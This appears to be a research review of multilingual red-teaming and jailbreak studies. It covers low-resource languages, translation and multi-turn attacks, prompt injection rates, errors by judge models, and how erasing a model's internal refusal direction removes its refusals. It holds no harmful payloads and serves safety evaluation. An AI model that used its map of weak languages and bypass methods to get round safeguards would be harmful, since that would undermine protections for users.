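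Native speakers also catch dangerous details in answers that look safe. When asked about a neighbour making unlicensed firearms, a model advised the English speaker to avoid contact and report it to the authorities, but advised the Farsi speaker to talk to the neighbour. In another case, a model refused in Farsi to reveal defence secrets but recommended sending such information through messaging apps popular with Farsi speakers. In 21 of 496 cases, the Farsi answer was unacceptable and the English one was fine, usually because of a detail like these. The judge model accepted all 21 Farsi answers.

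Tests translated from English can miss harms that have no English equivalent. The Frontier Model Forum cites a red-teaming challenge in Singapore in which more than 350 participants from nine Asian countries looked for stereotypes in regional languages. They elicited more than 1,000, many of which would mean little to someone outside the community concerned.

### What the joint test measured

The institutes counted an answer as acceptable if it was safe and relevant to the prompt. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The other languages tended to score slightly below English, and all were within about 10 to 15 points of it. But on privacy, English scored 8 points below the best other language on one model and 14 points below on the other.

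Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest, especially outside English. However, all 251 prompts in this category were prompt injections, which try to make a model disregard earlier instructions, such as an instruction to keep a password secret. Many contain no request that refusal training covers. The testers also put the instructions and the attack in the same message, which makes it harder for a model to tell which to follow. The result is therefore weak evidence about how models handle requests for harmful information.

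There is better evidence that language matters for prompt injection. The Japanese team found that attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, while attacks on the other succeeded 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English. The Korean team found 127 cases in which the Korean and English answers really differed, and the attack worked only in Korean in 98 of them and only in English in 29. The type of attack mattered at least as much. In French, both models handled more than 90% of one type safely but only 20% of another.

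The judge and the human annotators disagreed most in Japanese (18.9% of cases) and Telugu (15.0%), followed by Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). The Japanese team published a breakdown for 400 prompts on each model, which shows the forms these disagreements can take.

| Verdicts on 800 Japanese answers | Number |
|---|---|
| Judge and people agreed | 582 |
| Both accepted the answer, but only the people called it a refusal | 159 |
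| Judge accepted an answer that the people rejected | 59 |
| Judge rejected an answer that the people accepted | 0 |

Most of the disagreements were about what counts as a refusal, which matters little if the answer was safe either way. But the judge missed 59 of the 111 answers that the human raters rejected. A search that relied on this judge would have estimated the rate of unacceptable answers at about 10% for the first model and 3% for the second, compared with the human raters' 20% and 7.5%.

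The judge often misclassified answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content. It also missed refusals in Farsi unless they came at the start. Annotators noted that the models avoided direct refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where bluntness can seem impolite. Counting every answer that isn't a direct refusal as a successful attack could therefore overstate the danger in those languages.

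The human verdicts also have problems. Most languages had few annotators, and some had only one. The annotators could see which model had answered and what the judge had decided, which may have biased their verdicts towards the judge's. Four Korean reviewers disagreed with each other on several prompts, and some reviewers changed their minds when they read the same answer again.

### Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

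A model can give a harmless answer because it recognized that a request was harmful or because it didn't understand the request. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) asked native speakers to score these two possibilities separately. They tested six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English.

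The team started with 400 English prompts. They adapted 172 from existing datasets, replacing general references with Nigerian institutions, ethnic groups and materials, and the other 228 were new. They do not say who wrote the new prompts but state that no AI tool created or modified them. A Yoruba linguist corrected a machine translation into Yoruba, and a native speaker translated the prompts into Pidgin by hand. The prompts are therefore about Nigeria but were not originally written in Yoruba or Pidgin.

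Two native speakers of each language judged whether each answer was harmful, whether it was helpful and whether it showed that the model had understood the prompt.

| Model | English: refused | English: harmful | Yoruba: refused | Yoruba: harmful | Yoruba: understood | Pidgin: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 47% | 18% | 1% | 41% | 72% | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 16% | 0% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
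| Aya 101 | 5% | 60% | 0% | 25% | 28% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 34% | 0% | 11% | 8% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% | 13% | 55% | 6% | 92% | 12% |
| Qwen3 32B | 34% | 13% | 1% | 1% | 8% | 28% |

Qwen3 understood only 8% of the Yoruba prompts, yet it would rank as the safest model in that language if a search measured only harmful answers. Gemini's low rate of harmful answers is much better evidence of safety, because it understood 92% of the prompts and refused more than half. GPT-4o mini failed most clearly, since it usually understood Yoruba but almost never refused, and 41% of its answers were harmful.

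The results also help explain why *Minionese* and *A Translational Note* reported such different rates for Llama 3.1 8B in Yoruba (100% and at most 10.7%). The native speakers found that the model refused nothing and gave harmful answers 11% of the time, so both figures could be roughly right. Even the 11% may overstate the danger, since it is higher than the share of prompts the model understood. Llama sometimes repeated the prompt word for word, and an annotator could reasonably mark a repeated ethnic insult as harmful although the attacker gained nothing from it.

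The attack success rate rose for four of the six models in Pidgin but for only two in Yoruba, so the conclusion by Anyanwu and colleagues that attacks succeeded more often in the Nigerian languages for most models holds for Pidgin but not for Yoruba. Annotators scored a 30% sample of the answers, so each figure in the table is based on about 120 answers and has a margin of error of up to 9 points either way. The comprehension scores also look inconsistent. GPT-4o mini was scored as understanding 50% of the English prompts, a lower share than in Yoruba, perhaps because annotators marked some of its refusals as failures to understand.

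The rate of harmful answers also varied with the kind of harm. Across the six models, 44% of Pidgin prompts about cultural stereotypes drew harmful answers, compared with 27% of Pidgin requests for harmful instructions. Tests built mainly from requests for instructions would miss much of this weakness.

### Conversations in four African languages

The study by Marx and Dunaiski, published in May 2026, shows what people add when they can also respond to the model. It covers Afrikaans, Swahili (Kiswahili), Xhosa (isiXhosa) and Zulu (isiZulu). The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-3-mini. Their developers released them between May 2024 and early 2025, about one to two years before the study came out.

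With single translated requests, only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time in any language, reaching 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Marx and Dunaiski contrast this with the 83% that Deng and colleagues measured for ChatGPT in Swahili in 2023. That comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the 83% must come from the tests that added an English role-play prompt. Without that prompt, only 44.8% of requests got a harmful answer from ChatGPT in at least one language.

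For the multi-turn test, the researchers took 55 conversations from a collection in which people had jailbroken a model in English. They translated the attacker's messages with Google Translate and sent them one by one, regardless of the model's answers. Native speakers then started from the same conversations, correcting the first message and adapting the later ones to the model's answers. They could send up to ten messages.

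| Language | Fixed messages | Human red-teamers | Gain in points | Range between red-teamers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | 15.3 | 79% to 94% |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | 20.0 | 87% to 91% |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | 1.0 | One person |
| Zulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | 12.7 | 29% to 79% |
| Xhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | 12.3 | 37% to 74% |

The gap between these results and those for single requests is partly due to how the prompts were selected. The fixed messages came from conversations that had already worked on some model, while the single requests were not chosen that way. Even so, rates of 46% to 73% are far above any in the single-turn test, and MM-ART also found that longer conversations produced more unsafe answers.

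Marx and Dunaiski report that human red-teaming raised the average success rate from 59.8% to 75.8%. Both averages include English. The five human rates in the table have a simple average of 72.1%, so the 75.8% figure seems to give more weight to languages with more conversations. For the four African languages alone, the simple average rose from 56.6% to 68.1%, a gain of 11.5 points compared with 16 in the reported averages.

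The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the fixed messages went to all seven models while the human red-teamers tested only GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok. The models they didn't test included Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, the two most vulnerable, so it is unclear which way the difference biases the result.

Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor in whether these attacks succeed. The fixed messages did produce more nonsensical and irrelevant answers in Zulu and Xhosa, the two languages with the worst machine translations. But human red-teamers gained more in English (15 points), where there was no translation to correct, than in Zulu or Xhosa. Much of their gain probably came from being able to react to the model's answers.

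Swahili's small gain is also uncertain because it comes from one person and 30 conversations. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 45% to 80%.

Differences between individual speakers complicate the search for a model's weakest language. One Zulu speaker succeeded 29% of the time and another 79%, a wider gap than between the averages for any two languages. Anyone who hired only the first speaker would have concluded that Zulu was fairly safe. English was the weakest language when the messages were fixed.

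### What developers disclose

Developers have far more access to their models than these teams do, but outsiders can judge their multilingual testing only from what developers publish. Of the 24 reports that Yong and colleagues surveyed in 2025, only 5 described multilingual safety training and red-teaming. The share would be even lower if it included leading models that have no report.

Even developers who report such tests may cover few languages. Meta's report on Llama 3 gave red-teaming results for eight languages, six of them high-resource. Yong and colleagues note that developers mostly red-team the languages they use in fine-tuning, although models learn others in pretraining. Other developers have since adapted Llama 3 to Indonesian, which was not one of the eight.

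The Frontier Model Forum wrote in July 2026 that safety training is rarely done in languages other than English, and then only in a few high-resource ones. The Forum named no company, but its statement has some value as evidence because it is the developers' own association.

Newer disclosures give some information about languages and some about safety. In its public summary of GPT-6 Astra's training data, OpenAI describes the data as multilingual, with strong English coverage and substantial representation of the EU's official languages, but does not say in which languages the model was trained to refuse. In a separate overview, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and from human red-teamers. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8 in multi-turn tests.

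Overall results like these can hide a weak language even more easily than an average over languages, if few of the test requests are in that language. Suppose 2% of a developer's test requests are in Zulu, and the model complies with half of those and 1% of the rest. The overall rate would be only about 2%. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends reporting results by language, by dialect or script where relevant, by type of harm and by method of attack, along with how often the graders disagreed. It also recommends checking judge models separately in each language.

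For the most dangerous subjects, the Forum wants testers to measure how much a model adds to what a person could already do with other tools. This takes a native speaker who is also an expert in biology or hacking, and few people are both. Export controls may also limit who can see the test questions, and each translator or translation service that handles them could leak them. These are good reasons to keep the questions private, but developers could still publish the success rate for each language.

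## Telling real failures from errors of translation and scoring

A search for the language in which a model is least safe selects the one with the highest score. Weak refusal training, a bad translation and a mistaken judge can all produce the same high score, so the search can select a language in which the test works badly over one in which the model really is unsafe.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the judge's share of the problem. Let *α* be the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of all other answers that it wrongly counts as harmful. The measured rate is then, on average,

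$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \mathrm{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha)$$

Suppose that a model gives harmful answers 2% of the time in both Thai and Lao, and that the judge catches 90% of them in both. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of the other answers in Thai and 10% in Lao, the measured rates will be 2.8% and 11.6%, and Lao will look like the weak point. Testing Lao on new requests with the same judge will give about 11.6% again. False positives also matter more as models get safer, since there are fewer real failures and more harmless answers for the judge to get wrong.

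*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested five attacks on four open models, using requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. People labelled 6,642 answers that a judge model had marked as harmful. One attack, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of each request. In one comparison it looked like the best attack, but it came last once the researchers multiplied each success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that were harmful. The answers did not become clearly more harmful as the attacks went on.

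Four judges did little better than chance on a balanced set of answers that had all convinced a fifth judge. Their error rate on answers in general may be lower, but a search that maximizes a judge's score collects answers of this kind.

### How a false success arises

A request can lose its harmful meaning in translation, so that the model answers a harmless question and a judge that only looks for refusals counts the answer as a safety failure. Bad translation can also hide a real weakness, because a garbled request gets a confused answer. Marx and Dunaiski warn that translating answers back into English for scoring may distort them too. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* scores the original answers instead, because its GPT-4o judge was more accurate on them in early trials.

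The model may also comply and give a useless answer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this with questions that have known answers. They made models refuse mathematics, through instructions or extra training, and then used jailbreaks to get the answers anyway. The "tax" is the share of the model's normal accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{accuracy of the jailbroken answers}}{\text{normal accuracy}}$$

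Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 44.5% of the hardest competition problems. An attack that translated the problems into Chinese, Serbian and Swahili reduced that accuracy by more than 40%, which would leave the model solving fewer than 27%. Part of the drop is probably ordinary weakness at mathematics in other languages, but the attacker still gets wrong answers, whatever the cause.

Judge models can misread a language even when the answer is clear. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, translated 356 English questions and answers into five languages and had six judge models evaluate every version. Since the meaning should be the same in each language, the verdicts should match. On the 56 questions about violence and similar harms, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Command-A each gave matching safety verdicts across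 languages about 95% of the time. After a correction for chance agreement, Gemini scored 0.80 out of 1 and Command-A only 0.37. A judge that labels nearly everything safe will give matching verdicts most of the time, even if it evaluates the answers poorly. The correction can be too harsh when one verdict dominates, as the team notes, so a low score is a warning and not proof of a bad judge.

A judge can make the opposite mistake and flag too much. Yang, Roth and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity*, found that one safety classifier scored better outside English than in English on the XSafety benchmark, but also wrongly flagged more harmless text in low-resource languages. XSafety contains only unsafe requests, so a classifier that flags too much looks accurate on it. The classifiers they tested are old, but any judge checked only on harmful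 text could look accurate for the same reason.

Finally, a tester may count anything short of a refusal as a success, as *Minionese* did. This rule gives steadier results across languages than judging whether answers are safe, but it measures harm less well. On the violent questions in the test by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, the six judges scored between 0.86 and 0.99 for consistency across languages when deciding whether an answer was a refusal, and between 0.37 and 0.80 when deciding whether it was safe.

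### An audit of 1.9 million answers

Max Zhang, Ameen Patel and colleagues at Stanford tried to separate these causes in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, published in May 2026. They sent MultiJail's 315 requests in ten languages to 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, mostly smaller, cheaper versions such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They ran each model at up to four settings for the randomness of its answers, which made 61 configurations. They sent every request to each configuration ten times in each language, which comes to about 1.9 million answers.

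GPT-5.2 scored each answer from 5 for a clear refusal down to 1 for full compliance, and the team counted a score of 4 or 5 as safe. They then fitted a model from educational testing, where examiners use it to find questions that are unfair to one group of students:

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(a_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

Here *σ* turns any number into a probability. *θ* is the model's general safety, and *δ* is how much that changes in language *L*. *β* is how hard request *i* is to refuse in English, *γ* is the extra difficulty of the language, and *τ* is the remaining difficulty specific to that request in that language. The factor *a* is larger for requests that separate safe models from unsafe ones more sharply. A large *τ* means the request is unusually hard to refuse in that language, which may reflect a real weakness or a fault in the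 test.

To check the judge, GPT-5.2, two of the researchers scored 300 answers, 30 in each language, and agreed with it on 93.2% and 96.6% of them. Native speakers read the answers in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and the researchers used Google Translate for the other languages. The check supports large differences in failure rates but not small ones. Both researchers agreed with the judge on all 30 answers in Swahili, but a sample that small is compatible with an error rate of up to about 9.5%. The researchers and the judge disagreed on 3% to 7% of answers, and most GPT, Claude and DeepSeek configurations had failure rates in that range or lower. When the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge instead, the failure rate of GPT-4o mini rose from 6.6% to 9.7%.

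The dataset's translations were worse than one would expect from native speakers. Three other native speakers rated 945 of them in Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found noticeable problems in 106 (11%), including 40 they called poor or unintelligible. Six of the requests with the most extreme gaps were severe mistranslations. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car had become one about warming it up, and a question about selling drugs to children had become one about selling medicine. In Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink had become one about secretly drinking it.

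The judge still counted 57% of the answers to the Bengali car question as unsafe. Versions of that request in seven languages accounted for seven of the 15 largest gaps in the study. Mistranslation may not be the only reason, since the Thai version had almost as large a gap as the Bengali one and was not among the six severe mistranslations.

Across the whole dataset, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in *τ*, because most of the translations were good. But the average gap was 0.58 for poor translations and 0.13 for good ones. Disagreement between judges also had only a weak relationship with *τ* overall, but three judge models split on 17.7% of the answers to the 100 most extreme requests, compared with 9.8% of the others. Researchers can therefore mostly ignore these errors when explaining the average gap, but a search for the largest gap will run into them.

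Some accurate translations also produced large gaps. Speakers looked at 30 perfect translations with extreme values of *τ* and found a cultural mismatch in 12. For example, requests that mentioned the FBI or American Social Security numbers may have seemed less threatening to readers outside the United States. Cultural mismatch is a plausible cause of the gaps, but 30 cases are too few to establish it.

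### When English is the weakest language

Most of the tests described so far found that models refuse most reliably in English. In the Stanford audit, however, 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English. The 22 were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Some of these configurations share a model, but with only one configuration counted per model, English was still the weakest language for six of the 16 models.

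Grok may have looked safer in other languages because it didn't understand the requests. To test this, the team had GPT-4.1 mini check Grok's answers for signs of incomprehension, such as a request for a translation or a reply on an unrelated subject.

| Language | Unsafe answers from Grok | Signs of incomprehension | Unsafe after removing these |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0% | 0.6% | 22.3% |
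| Javanese | 15.4% | 4.0% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 14.7% | 1.8% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 12.3% | 0.7% | 12.5% |

Removing these answers hardly changed the rates, and English stayed at least six points above the others. But the check treated every refusal as a sign of understanding, so a model that spotted one alarming word in Javanese and refused without following the rest would pass. Testing harmless Javanese requests that contain similar words would show whether this happens.

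The evidence for Grok is strong because the differences between languages are too large for judge error to explain easily. In the eight configurations that answer without reasoning first, the failure rate was 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. The evidence for DeepSeek is much weaker because it failed on only about 3% of requests overall. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge cut one configuration's rate from 2.8% to about 2%. At rates this low, a few mistaken verdicts could change which language ranks last.

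The researchers also read 300 pairs of requests and answers from the configurations that did worst in English, and confirmed that the English answers gave detailed help while the matching answers in low-resource languages were short refusals. They then repeated the test on part of XSafety, with one answer per request, and English was again the weakest language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53. But eight of the Grok configurations had dropped off the list and eight GPT configurations had joined it. The second test supports the claim that English can be a model's weakest language, but gives less support to claims about which models are weakest in English.

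Nobody knows why some models did worst in English. The requests in both datasets were originally written in English, so their slang and phrasing may work better in that language. The Stanford team doubts this, because all the models saw the same requests and only some did worst in English. Poor translations also went with slightly more unsafe answers, and if this explanation were right, there should have been fewer. Another possibility is that companies aim for different balances between helpfulness and caution, and that these balances carry over unevenly to other languages. The audit did not look inside the models, so it cannot settle the question.

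The weakest language also depends on the attack. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Claude Sonnet 4 gave unsafe answers to 6% of HarmBench requests in English and 1.5% in Bengali (12 and 3 out of 200) without a jailbreak. Adding a known jailbreak prompt lowered the rate to zero in English and raised it to 47.5% in Swahili. Across the paper's six models, English was the safest language for requests without a jailbreak and the least safe for an attack that rewrites requests as formal logic.

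A search that skips English can produce a "worst case" that is safer than the model's ordinary behaviour in English. A tester who tried Grok only in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali would have reported a worst rate of unsafe answers of 15.4%, while the rate in English was 22%. Testers should include English and give it as many tries as any other language.

### When two success rates can be compared

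Any claim that one language is weaker than another compares two success rates. One of the two conditions Chouldechova and colleagues set for such comparisons is conceptual coherence, which means that the rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare. This rules out comparing the success rate of one try with that of the best of many. It also rules out many comparisons between kinds of harm. If a model fails more often on theft than on self-harm, the theft requests may have been harder to refuse, because nobody has matched the difficulty of the two sets. Translating the same requests into every language avoids this problem as long as the translations preserve the difficulty, which the translation of the car question did not.

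The other condition, measurement validity, is that each rate measures what the tester says it does. First, the requests must be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that an earlier study had classed as banned political activity, and found only one where complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% in that category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. MultiJail has a milder version of this fault. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 English requests as harmless or mostly harmless, including one about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card.

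The judge must also make similar kinds of errors on both sides of the comparison, because equal overall accuracy can still produce a false difference. In one of their examples, two systems both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but it reports 60% for one and 46% for the other. They also cite a real case in which a rule-based judge scored an attack at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge scored it at 64% and 36%. Haiku therefore appears safer under the rule-based judge, but less safe under the ChatGPT judge.

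Running the same procedure in two languages is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic speech in Canada, where testers need one definition of toxic speech but different procedures for English and French. A multilingual search could likewise use a different judge model for each language, as long as all the judges apply the same definition and the tester knows each one's error rates.

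### Checks for a found worst case

If a search finds 40 successes in 100 requests in Javanese, compared with 5 in English, the tester should send each request several times before reporting Javanese as the model's weakest language. If the same 40 requests succeed every time, an attacker who tries each request ten times still gets 40. If every request has a 40% chance of success on each try, the attacker will get about 99. The Stanford team found more requests with mixed outcomes in low-resource languages than in English, so a single run is least reliable in the languages that searches are most likely to identify as weakest.

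Repeated sampling also helps when the judge is unreliable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. If only 30% of flagged answers are really harmful, one flagged answer is weak evidence, but five give an 83% chance that at least one is harmful. This assumes the judge's errors are independent, but a judge that misjudges one answer to a request will often misjudge the next.

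The tester should then try fresh requests, both to remove the luck of the first set and to check for translation errors. Using a different translator makes this a better test, because the same software may repeat its mistakes. Counting how many different requests succeed will also show whether the result depends on a few broken items.

A native speaker should read both the requests and the answers. If the speaker finds that ten of the 40 successes came from requests that had lost their harmful meaning, and the other translations are sound, the rate falls to 30 out of 90, or 33%. The speaker can also rewrite unnaturally phrased requests. Few existing datasets can replace this work. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of them on safety, and found that native speakers had written only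 eight in full.

Each harmful request also needs a harmless counterpart in the same language. If the model answers the counterpart with nonsense, its answer to the harmful request is probably worthless too. If it refuses both, a low attack success rate in that language reflects general caution or confusion rather than good judgement about harm. Testers can use questions with known answers, like those of Nikolić and colleagues, to measure how much of the model's ability remains in that language without anyone having to assess dangerous instructions.

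The last check is on the judge in that language. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) recommends validating both the judge model and its instructions for each language before use. Researchers often skip this step. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes studies that never compared the judge with people, and others that reported one agreement figure for several languages together. If speakers label a sample of Javanese answers, including some that the judge called safe, the tester can estimate the judge's two error rates and solve the earlier formula for the true rate:

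$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

If a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 20% of the others, a measured rate of 40% harmful answers implies a true rate of about 29%.

These checks can show that Javanese is less weak than it looked, but they cannot find a language that the judge wrongly scored as safe. If the judge misses many harmful answers in a language, as the judge in the Singapore-led test did in Japanese, a search might never pick that language. The tester should therefore also have speakers read some unflagged answers in languages the search passed over.

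## Why refusal fails across languages and what retraining repairs

Once a tester confirms that a model fails to refuse harmful requests in Javanese, the developer needs to know why. If the model doesn't recognize the requests as harmful, it probably needs to see more Javanese text. If it recognizes them and answers anyway, more refusal training might be enough. Researchers can try to tell these causes apart in open models, because they can record and change the models' internal computations.

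### The refusal direction

As a model reads a request, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that one direction in this space controls whether a chat model refuses. To find it, researchers run harmful and harmless requests through the model and subtract one average state from the other:

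$$\mathbf{r} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The chat models in the study refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Erasing a particular direction from their internal states made them refuse far fewer, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests too. The direction is therefore a cause of refusal and not just a by-product.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether the direction carries over between languages. They translated harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 other languages and computed the direction in several of them. Erasing the English direction made models comply with many more harmful requests in every language. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai worked as well, and compliance approached or passed 90% in almost every language.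 Adding the English direction had the opposite effect, cutting the compliance of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, to zero in most languages.

Yoruba was the exception. The three models the team studied most closely complied with 57% to 83% of harmful Yoruba requests before any modification, and adding the English direction cut Gemma's rate only from 58% to 28%. Wang and colleagues therefore limit their claim to "safety-aligned" languages, in which a model already refuses reliably. They also computed each direction only from harmful requests that the model leaned towards refusing. Their experiments show that when a model refuses, it does so in much the same way in every language, even though it could have learned a separate trigger for each. They leave open how often harmful requests in a given language lead to refusal.

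To explain why translation attacks still work, the team measured how clearly harmful and harmless requests separate inside the models. The separation was clearest in English, and the requests that got past refusal lay between the two groups. But poor separation does not explain why Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. On a scale from −1 to 1, its separation score was higher for Yoruba (0.32) than for German (0.22). Gemma was the only model in which Yoruba had the lowest score of the five languages measured.

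### Recognizing harm without refusing

Ifebi and colleagues used the *Minionese* requests to study recognition and refusal separately. To test recognition, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state and guesses whether the request was harmful or one of the harmless twins. If the probe does well, the model has encoded the difference somewhere. To test refusal, they measured how far each request moved the internal state *h* along the English refusal direction, and assumed that the model refuses once this passes a threshold *τ*:

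$$\hat{\mathbf{r}} \cdot \mathbf{h}(x) > \tau$$

| Tier | Languages | Can the probe detect harm? | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Nine, including Spanish and Korean | Yes | Models mostly refuse |
| 3 | Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi, Swahili | Yes | Signal often falls short of the threshold |
| 4 | Yoruba, Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Guarani, Javanese | Poorly, and barely better than chance in late layers for Yoruba and Zulu | Almost no signal along the refusal direction |

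This suggests that different languages need different repairs. A model that already encodes harm in Hindi needs a stronger link between that information and refusal, while a model that does not encode harm in Zulu must learn to recognize it there before any refusal mechanism can help. Ifebi and colleagues suggest strengthening the signal along the refusal direction for the third tier but have not tried it.

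The division between tiers is less clean than the table suggests. When the team classified the failures layer by layer, most were mixed, with both the harm signal and the refusal signal too weak. A few in the lowest tier were purely failures to recognize harm, and none occurred despite a strong harm signal. The probe's task may also have been easy, because GPT-5.4 wrote all the harmless twins and may have used similar substitutions throughout. The probe measurements cover only standard translation, so the paper's explanations of the other attacks, such as that mixing languages confuses the model about which language it is reading, are still conjectures.

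The relationship between the harm and refusal signals differed among the three models, although all have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Across languages, a stronger harm signal went with a weaker refusal signal in Aya (a correlation of −0.79) and Llama (−0.68), but with a stronger refusal signal in Qwen (+0.53).

A larger model may fail differently from a smaller one in the same language. In the Nigerian test by Anyanwu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B understood few of the Yoruba prompts, while GPT-4o mini understood most of them but almost never refused. In Yoruba, the first model seems to fail at recognition and the second at refusal. A developer therefore cannot tell from the resource tier alone which repair a language needs. The *Minionese* results are good evidence that both kinds of failure occur in small models, but weak evidence about which languages cause which failure in a large one.

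### Four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, dispute that refusal has a universal basis. They studied Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful requests, then wrote a second version of each that fitted local life and ways of speaking. For each language the team computed the difference between harmful and harmless requests, as in the formula for the refusal direction, and asked how much of the English direction it contained:

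$$\text{retained} = \frac{\mathbf{r}_{\text{English}} \cdot \mathbf{r}_{\text{language}}}{\mathbf{r}_{\text{English}} \cdot \mathbf{r}_{\text{English}}} \times 100$$

A value of 100% would mean that harmful requests in the language push the model towards refusal as strongly as English ones do. A negative value means that they push it slightly away from refusal.

| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
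|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Eleven of the twelve values are below 10%. The figures for the localized requests are similar, so unnatural translation does not explain the weak signal.

The findings of Oppong and colleagues conflict less with those of Wang and colleagues than the papers' titles suggest. Wang and colleagues studied languages in which the models refuse and treated Yoruba separately, while Oppong and colleagues chose languages in which small models have had little or no safety training. Both sets of results are compatible with a shared refusal mechanism that harmful requests in Hausa or Twi rarely trigger. The methods also differ in ways that would lower the figures for African languages. Wang and colleagues searched for the layer and position where the refusal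 direction had the most effect, and in Llama the similarity between languages peaked around layer 12. Oppong and colleagues examined layers 14 to 24 and reported layer 16 for every model.

Oppong and colleagues call their evidence correlational because they recorded internal states without changing them. The evidence is also only loosely linked to behaviour. The estimated probability that a model would begin a standard refusal phrase averaged about 1%, with Hausa at 3.6% and the other three languages at about 0.2%. Yet Hausa retained almost none of the English direction. The models also often repeated the prompt or switched languages, which lowers the probability of a refusal phrase for reasons unrelated to safety.

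The two 2026 studies disagree about Swahili. Oppong and colleagues found a substantial refusal signal in Llama only for Swahili, and their native speakers also judged Llama's Swahili refusals comparatively good. Ifebi and colleagues found that the main refusal direction barely separated harmful from harmless Swahili requests in any of their models, including Llama. A developer who relied on either study to decide whether Swahili needed repair could be badly misled, so measurements inside a model should supplement tests of its answers.

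### Refusal training in more languages

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried to repair refusal across languages by training the base version of Llama 2 7B on translated safety data. The data covered five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu). They compared supervised training on good answers with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and with Meta's own chat version of the model. The table gives harmful answers as a share of all relevant answers.

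| Training | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Supervised, all ten languages | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, all ten languages | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's chat model | 35.6% | 57.0% |

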